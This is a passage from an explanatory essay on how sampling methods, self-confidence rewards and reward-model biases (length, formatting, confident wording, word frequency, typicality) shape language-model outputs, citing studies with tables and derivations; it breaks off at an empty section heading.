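Unlike voting, which needs short answers that a program can match, sharpening needs only probabilities. It raises the probability of every whole text to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The idea comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), such training concentrates a model's output on solutions that were already likely under the base model, so a better sampler might achieve the same effect without training.

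Lowering the temperature is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole texts to a power, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues give an example with two possible first tokens, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. A leads to two texts with total probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and B leads to two with 0.25 each. No temperature can favour A at the first step, since the two tokens are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives A a weight of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17 and B a weight of 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, so A comes first 58% of the time.

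Exact sharpening would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximated it by repeated rewriting:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two versions' sharpened probabilities, corrected for how easily the rewriting step produces each.
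4. After ten such attempts, move on to the next block.

They tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The comparison models had received reinforcement learning on mathematics problems only.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Sharpened | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
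| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

This is the best evidence that probability can guide a model to better answers, since the sampler used no other information. But much of the gain came from low temperature alone, and the reinforcement learning baseline on Phi was easy to beat because the training had made that model worse at code. Karan and Du also found that α = 4 gave the best accuracy on mathematics, so favouring high probabilities even more strongly didn't help. Their method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The sampler in *Power-SMC* is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

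*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found that sharpening helped less on harder problems. The comparison was with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a tougher baseline than the unmodified base model. On MATH-500, sharpening added 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points across three models. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain, and Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 set. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

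They also found some of what sharpening misses. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, and the same model after reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. The two models' most probable next tokens differed at roughly 4% of positions. When the base model used the trained model's token at those positions and generated everything else itself, it solved 18.4%. When it instead started with the trained model's usual first word and then used its own most probable token wherever the two differed, it solved only 14.7%. At a small number of important steps, the base model's most probable token was not the better choice.

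Sharpening has done worse on open-ended prose. In 2020, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues sampled from the same kind of sharpened distribution, after discarding every text beyond the turning point of their curve. Raters still scored the results below those of ordinary token-by-token methods. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect this contrast if probability is a better sign of quality for solutions to a problem than for continuations of a story.

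Sharpening can also fail where voting succeeds. Suppose four different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, lead to the right answer, and one solution with a probability of 30% leads to a wrong answer. In a vote over many samples, the right answer wins by 40% to 30% if the remaining errors are spread across different answers. Sharpening with α = 4, however, gives the wrong solution about 20 times the combined weight of the four correct ones.

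### Confidence as a training reward

Voting and sharpening leave the model unchanged. Several groups have instead trained models to produce the answers they are already most confident in, which would remove the need for answer keys.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote as the reward. The model generated 64 answers to each question, and the most common answer became a provisional label. Answers that matched it received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The model trained on the test questions without their correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After training, its answers were more accurate on average than the original model's vote. On MATH-500, training with the correct answers did only slightly better.

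At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the label is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a 0, and the errors were so scattered that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of all outputs. In the example of the shared misconception, only 10% of the rewards would be correct, because the misconception would earn a 1 and the right answer a 0. Even the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are, because whenever the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

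He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where such training leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without answer keys.) Let m be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward for one round, with the usual penalty of strength β, the new probability would be

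m′ = m e^(1/β) / (m e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, the two questions from the voting example develop as follows:

| Round | Scattered errors: right answer | Misconception: wrong answer | Misconception: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 67% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 80% | 16% |
| 4 | 91% | 94% | 5% |

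In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. But as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its share, the model eventually gives it every time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the harmful case, where a popular wrong answer gains votes every round unless an outside tool corrects it.

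He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability per token as the reward, which rewards typicality directly. On 22 of the problems, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its most probable answer changed between right and wrong.

### Early gains

If training only amplifies first answers, large gains on whole benchmarks need explaining. Part of the explanation is presentation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three confidence rewards. One was self-certainty, the reward behind a method called Intuitor, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. Scores generally rose for about 20 training steps and then declined. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, they separated correct answers from correctly formatted ones on MATH500:

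| Training step | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

An automatic grader that accepts only answers in the required format would have recorded a gain of 28 problems by step 20, although the model was producing no more right answers than before. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong answers.) Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of approach, also became rarer during training, and this may help explain the later decline.

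Formatting probably also contributed to the TTRL gains. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, which suggests that the model often failed to stop before TTRL. But formatting is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a reasoning model that had already been trained extensively, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

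Learning also carries over from one problem to another. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly every majority answer was wrong still improved on two other mathematics tests. The labels can't have taught it the answers to those tests, so the benefit must have come from a more general change, such as greater confidence on problems where its first answer was right.

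### Later collapse

With about 17,000 training problems, the gains didn't last. Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first did as well with majority rewards as with rewards based on correct answers, but then its agreement with its own majority kept rising while its accuracy fell. When He and colleagues varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

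The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding a response's total probability made responses too short, while rewarding average confidence over tokens led the model to pad them with repetition. Search had produced the same two faults, empty translations and loops, but here the model learned them in training. Performance deteriorated more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. The voting reward depends only on final answers, so a model can't raise it simply by repeating likely words.

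Stability also depended on the number of problems: over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. This helps explain why TTRL, which trains on one small benchmark at a time, looked successful. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. They measured about twice as much drift from the original model with 512 problems as with 32.

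The single-question formula can't explain this collapse, because it predicts that each question will settle on its own initial majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to links between questions, which can move all of them towards a common answer. It found more collapse with larger training sets and with base models whose outputs were more varied.

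Collapse also depended on the starting model. With majority rewards, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while more than 80% of the rewards for a distilled Qwen reasoning model stayed correct throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose the time to collapse as a test of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one that takes little compute.

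### When good answers agree

These results suggest that high probability is a sign of quality when good outputs agree with one another and errors differ. Mathematics problems often meet this condition, because different correct solutions reach the same number while mistakes lead to many different ones. Stories don't, because good stories have little in common, and what they do share tends to be generic. A question such as why summers are warmer than winters may not meet it either, since many people who get it wrong believe that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer.

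You can't tell from a model's confidence whether the condition holds. In the two voting examples, the right answer wins one vote with 40% and the misconception wins the other with 50%. A wide lead over the runner-up isn't enough either, because a more common misconception could lead by just as much. Telling a right answer from a popular mistake takes evidence from outside the model, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code or a reader who knows the subject.

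## Why do reward models favour long, formatted and common answers?

Reward models should supply some of that outside evidence, since they learn from people's choices between answers, but the data doesn't include the reasons for those choices. The model has to learn from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, and length and layout are much easier to detect than a factual error.

### How a feature earns points

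For each comparison, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer contains a list. If raters choose the list in a fraction q of the pairs where only one answer has one, the average loss is lowest when the list earns a bonus of

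b = log(q / (1 − q))

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, which gives a bonus of 0.64. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a bonus of 0.18.

Giving lists a higher score is reasonable when a reward model has no other evidence of quality, because a list may indicate that an answer is well organised. A model that could assess organisation directly would give most of the credit to that instead. Without that ability, it rewards lists even in answers where they add nothing.

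Ranking then exaggerates the preference. If two answers have the same content but one is laid out as a list, a reward model that has learned the 65.5% exactly will score the list 0.64 higher every time. Raters would pick the list in about two out of three such pairs, but a system that keeps the higher-scoring answer will pick it in all of them. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that even less than 1% of biased data was enough to inject a significant format bias.

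### Longer answers, higher scores

The preference for length is the best documented. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then used them to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and source of preferences | General questions, human raters | Technical questions, upvotes | Dialogue, machine-made labels |
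| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and comparing rewards within each band. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which is about 2% of the gain. Nearly all the gain came from answers getting longer. The 2% is rough because the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the answers stayed shorter and the within-band share was 15%.

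The skew in the data doesn't fully explain these correlations, since WebGPT had the weakest skew and the strongest correlation. Singhal and colleagues therefore tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, which suggests that it had learned little from them. Its confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, and so did the great majority of its confident mistakes. A small set of easy pairs may have taught the model to rely on length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often.

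They also replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has the target length L. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the model before this training 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

These results don't show that the learned rewards taught the models only to write longer answers. The simulated annotators were language models and may have favoured long answers. Training with the formula also changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged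 padding by repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

### Some newer reward models penalise length

Developers have since curated their data against length bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models on grade-school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is wordy or not.

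The oldest of the five models, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it often picked the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models instead became less accurate when the correct answer was wordy, sometimes scoring a shorter wrong answer higher.

Other recent measurements show a mild preference for length or none. *PIKA* (2025) analysed a reward model's choices among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest answer won 30.8% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied 12,249 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on the votes after they controlled for citations and content. But two general-purpose models, Gemma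 and Qwen, strongly favoured longer answers when they judged the same pairs, while Skywork-Critic, a model trained for such comparisons, hardly did.

Answers can also grow longer when the reward isn't learned from raters' comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that scored answers against checklists. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Rewarding completeness can therefore end up rewarding length.

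### Style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test how far style can outweigh content. It has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. Each answer came in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown (headings, bold type and lists). Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, hard if the wrong answer does, and normal if the styles match.

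| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models tested, yet it did worse than random guessing on the hard comparisons, with an accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The bias can also favour plain, short answers, as it does in SOLAR.

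One reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which made it wrong. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

The headline scores don't separate the effect of length from that of formatting, because the elaborate styles are also much longer. In the general-knowledge part, concise answers averaged 40 tokens, while detailed plain-text answers averaged 351 when right and 406 when wrong. Even the normal comparisons therefore gave some wrong answers a small advantage in length.

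Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the features separately by rewriting answers to add one at a time. Because rewriting changes other things too, they had a language model rewrite each altered answer to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Human raters then judged 100 pairs for each feature. The four reward models and three general-purpose judges in the study preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordy version 60.1%.

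People liked the lists too, and reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the correlation was +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices. The models therefore seem to have learned the preference for lists correctly from their raters, at least in direction, while their preferences for jargon and vagueness look like overgeneralisation.

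Reward models also favour confident wording. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and reasoning questions. A reward model that can identify the correct answer should ideally rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

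Reward models are suspected of favouring a growing list of features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, and *BiasReducer* (2026) also tests for flattery, appeals to authority and assertiveness.

### What Arena voters reward

Some of these preferences are visible in the votes themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes produce a ranking through the Bradley–Terry formula. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added style to that formula. The probability that model A beats model B became

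σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × z)

where z is the difference between the two answers on some style feature and γ is the weight the votes give it. (With several features, each adds its own term.) The difference is proportional, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500.

The weight for length was 0.249, so one unit of normalised length difference would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. Lists had a weight of 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because formatted answers also tend to be longer. Much of the apparent preference for Markdown in these votes may therefore be a preference for length.

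Controlling for all four features changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, also used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

Neither analysis shows that style caused the votes. A good explanation of a hard problem is often long because it shows its steps, so part of its quality would appear in the regression as an effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites are better evidence about causation because they change the style of a given answer, though far fewer people took part.

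### Is any of this typicality?

If typicality means total probability, a preference for typical text would favour short answers, which is the opposite of length bias. Searching for the highest total probability led to empty translations, while older reward models scored longer text higher.

Long answers can have a high or low average log-probability per token. Repetition raises the average, and the models that He and colleagues trained to maximise it learned to pad. Specific, surprising facts lower it. Because a length bonus rewards both kinds of long answer, length bias is better described as a preference for answers that resemble approved ones. Approved answers happened to be longer in the training data, whether or not they were more predictable.

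Jargon fits the typicality account even less well. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrites turned a remark about healthy blood pressure into "hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation". They didn't measure its probability, but it seems unlikely that a language model would assign it a higher probability than the original wording.

Liu and colleagues' tests also suggest that reward differs from probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model can then score answers itself. The reward is the logarithm of its probability for an answer minus the logarithm of the probability under the model before training. Liu and colleagues scored answers with and without this subtraction, using models trained on four preference datasets. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 44.6% to 54.4% without the subtraction,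 which is close to guessing, and 57.5% to 62.1% with it. Much of what preference training had added showed up only after they subtracted the original model's probability. Part of the improvement may come from length, though, since total probabilities fall as answers get longer and the subtraction removes much of that effect.

Across languages, less predictable text tended to score higher. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared average reward with average negative log-probability for four reward models on four kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 14 of the 16 combinations and averaged 0.38. This is weak evidence about individual answers, because each data point is a whole language and the log-probabilities are totals, which also depend on how many tokens a language needs. Tan and colleagues had found that, among individual texts from a Llama 2 model, more likely texts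 scored higher.

Some style preferences could still come from predictability. "The answer is" may be a more predictable opening than an admission of doubt. Markdown is common in assistants' output, so it may be typical for an assistant even where it is unusual for a base model. *OffsetBias*, by Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), describes two more preferences that predictability might explain, found mainly in model judges. Some judges preferred an answer that continued the text in the prompt over one that followed the instruction, and Park and colleagues suggest that the continuation may have been more likely. Judges also favoured familiar facts and idioms over answers that met the request precisely.

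The controlled comparison described earlier would test this, using answers that match in quality and length but differ in perplexity. The answers would also need the same layout, so one might use common words and the other rarer synonyms. If the reward followed probability more closely than the raters' choices did, the next step would be to check whether the apparent bonus for lists or confidence shrank after controlling for probability.

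Another way to test whether probability affects the reward is to change the base model. Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Text that is typical for one language model may be less typical for another. If probability affects the reward, two reward models trained on the same preference data but built from different base models should give scores that differ in the same direction as their base models' probabilities.

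### Common words score higher

Length and layout hardly matter in one-word answers, and a computer can check every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000. The researchers repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with how often each word occurs in English.

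| Question | Models that scored common words higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The last column corrects for sentiment because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. "Love" is both a frequent word and a reasonable answer to the first two questions, so a preference for positive words can look like a preference for frequent ones. For "worst", sentiment can instead hide a preference for frequent words, since common words tend to be too positive to be good answers, and the frequency effect became slightly more widespread after the correction. Some of the fall in the first two rows could also reflect smaller samples, because the corrected analysis can use only words with a sentiment rating.

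Christian and colleagues suggest that word frequency influences the reward through the base model. The "worst" result is the strongest support for this, while the "best" result mostly disappears once sentiment is included. Frequency also differs from typicality as defined here, because a word can be common in English and still be a very unlikely answer to this question. One small Gemma-based model gave high scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, and ranked it above "hope".

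### Same preference data, different scores

The clearest sign that reward models inherit preferences from their base models comes from two reward models by the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma ranked "love" highest as the greatest thing ever, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was a pattern. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the question and ten reward models, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The log-probabilities of small Llama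 and Gemma models showed the same split, even before instruction training.

To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward. Recall that ideal preference training with penalty strength β turns a model p into p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for r gives the reward that would turn any model p₁ into any other model p₂:

r(y) = β × log(p₂(y) / p₁(y)) + c

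where c is the same for every answer to a given question. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4. With β = 1, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama includes log 4, or 1.39, for "Freedom". If the probabilities for "Love" are 0.6 and 0.1, its reward is log(1/6), or −1.79.

The formula can give a high score to a token that neither model would write. A meaningless token with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, for example, gets 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the invented example, "Freedom" then gets 0.35, "Love" gets −0.63 and the meaningless token gets almost 0. For the real models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" came first out of more than 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only the marker for bold text, which Gemma was more likely than Llama to put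 at the start of its answer. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried.

They then ran a version of the base-model test, training reward models from those two small models with the same settings and comparisons and checking the rankings every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after about that many comparisons.

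Since nothing else differed between the runs, this shows that the starting model affects the reward, but not that the reward model uses probability itself. Gemma may represent "love" as closer to "greatest" than Llama does, which would raise both the word's probability and its later score. The experiment also covered only groups of value words. A direct test of typicality would check, across many kinds of words, whether differences in reward between two retrained models follow differences in log-probability between their base models.

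### From one word to a long answer

A question such as "what is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, and raters seldom compare single words. Preference data therefore provide little guidance for scoring one-word answers, so tendencies learned in pretraining can have more influence. The reward model has far more information for judging a page of working on a mathematics problem. A small bonus for common words might no longer matter there, or it might add up over hundreds of words. One-word tests can't show which happens, and they can't detect any effect of how predictably one word follows another.

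Christian, Kirk and colleagues began to study longer answers. Scoring every possible sentence is infeasible, so they used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The results were often ungrammatical. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" praised "authentic Love" and continued "Keep it imperfections beautiful". A reward model that mainly measured probability would give such a string a very low score. However, the search looks for extremes, so its results are weak evidence of how the same model would rank two ordinary paragraphs.

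Fein and colleagues studied complete answers, which is closer to ordinary use, and found that reward models systematically favoured or penalised answers according to how similar they were to the writing of particular language models. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. A leak would produce that preference, but similarity to other models' writing could lower a score as well as raise it, so the effect isn't a general preference for predictable text.

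## Does a human preference for familiar text make models narrower?

Reward models get some of their preferences from base models and others from the raters who compared the training answers. If raters like familiar text, an assistant trained to please them should write more of it, and may end up giving nearly everyone the same answer. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same one, about coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias, the raters' preference for familiar text, plays a central role in it. Others have taken up the explanation, including *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), which describes the bias as "a root cause of mode collapse".

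### Why raters might like familiar text

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words and unfamiliar characters, some of them many times, and asked how good their meanings were likely to be. People guessed better meanings for those they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review found this mere-exposure effect in a large body of later experiments. A related idea is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman argued in 2004 that people get more aesthetic pleasure from things they process easily, and a 2009 review by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer linked fluency to judgments of truth. Predictable text is familiar and easy to read, so Zhang and colleagues expect raters to favour it over equally good but less conventional text.

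Findings about nonsense words may not apply to jokes, however, since a joke suffers if the listener can see the punchline coming. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) start instead from the expectation that readers prefer interesting and surprising literature.

But raters differ from ordinary readers, and they may have no firm opinion about the answers they compare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often form preferences on the spot, and that the wording and order of the options can sway them. In one of their tests, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their tests didn't cover typicality, but easy-to-read text probably sways raters without firm opinions the most.

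### Equally correct, but more typical

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. The weight α measures typicality bias. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

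To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took the 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model that predicted which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would therefore be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. Across all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

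In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues extended the check to four other datasets. For 2,500 pairs from each, they counted how often each of five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer.

| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Preferred answer was more typical |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
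| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork | People and models | 58.8–61.7% |

The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no preference. UltraFeedback can't be used to show a human bias because its judgments came from GPT-4. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may also have been more accurate. The HelpSteer regression is much stronger evidence.

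### What the match leaves out

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, coherence and completeness. Clear writing is often more predictable than muddled writing, so a rater who cared only about clarity could produce a positive α without preferring familiar text. This is a serious possibility because the 2020 study of GPT-2 continuations found that ratings rose with probability over nearly the whole range of text that random sampling produces. An obvious next step would be to add HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity ratings to the regression.

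Length is another possible confounder. The beginning of a text is usually the hardest part for a language model to predict, so longer texts tend to score as more predictable per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) encountered this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they measured the predictability of stories. One model had written only the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token when they left out the writing prompt. Including the prompt gives the scoring model some context, but later words still have more context than earlier ones. If HelpSteer raters liked longer answers, α may therefore include some of that preference.

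The regression shows that, among answers with the same correctness rating, more typical answers tend to be rated more helpful, but it doesn't show that raters would choose the more typical of two otherwise identical answers.

### How a small bias could narrow a model

Suppose the bias is real. Preference training with the usual penalty looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

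The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when π and π_ref agree and grows as π moves away from π_ref. Four steps give the best π for a given prompt.

1. Write the objective as a sum over answers: Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].
2. At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the sum. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer.
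3. Solve for π(y). This gives the optimum quoted in earlier sections, π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Substitute the biased reward. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), typicality adds to the exponent of π_ref. The noise ε is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels.

The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The objective is strictly concave, so this optimum is unique. Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so only γ changes the base model's probabilities. This is the whole-text sharpening described earlier, where the exponent was called α. Suppose a base model can produce three equally good jokes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

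| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (γ = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| α = β (γ = 2) | 66% | 24% | 11% | 50% |
| α = 4β (γ = 5) | 92% | 7% | 1% | 85% |

A rater's slight preference for typical text can thus have a large effect if β is small. The bias also puts unusual answers at a disadvantage even when they are better. Without the bias, joke C becomes as likely as joke A once its true reward is higher by 0.92β, but with γ = 5 the difference must be five times as large.

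### Per token or per text?

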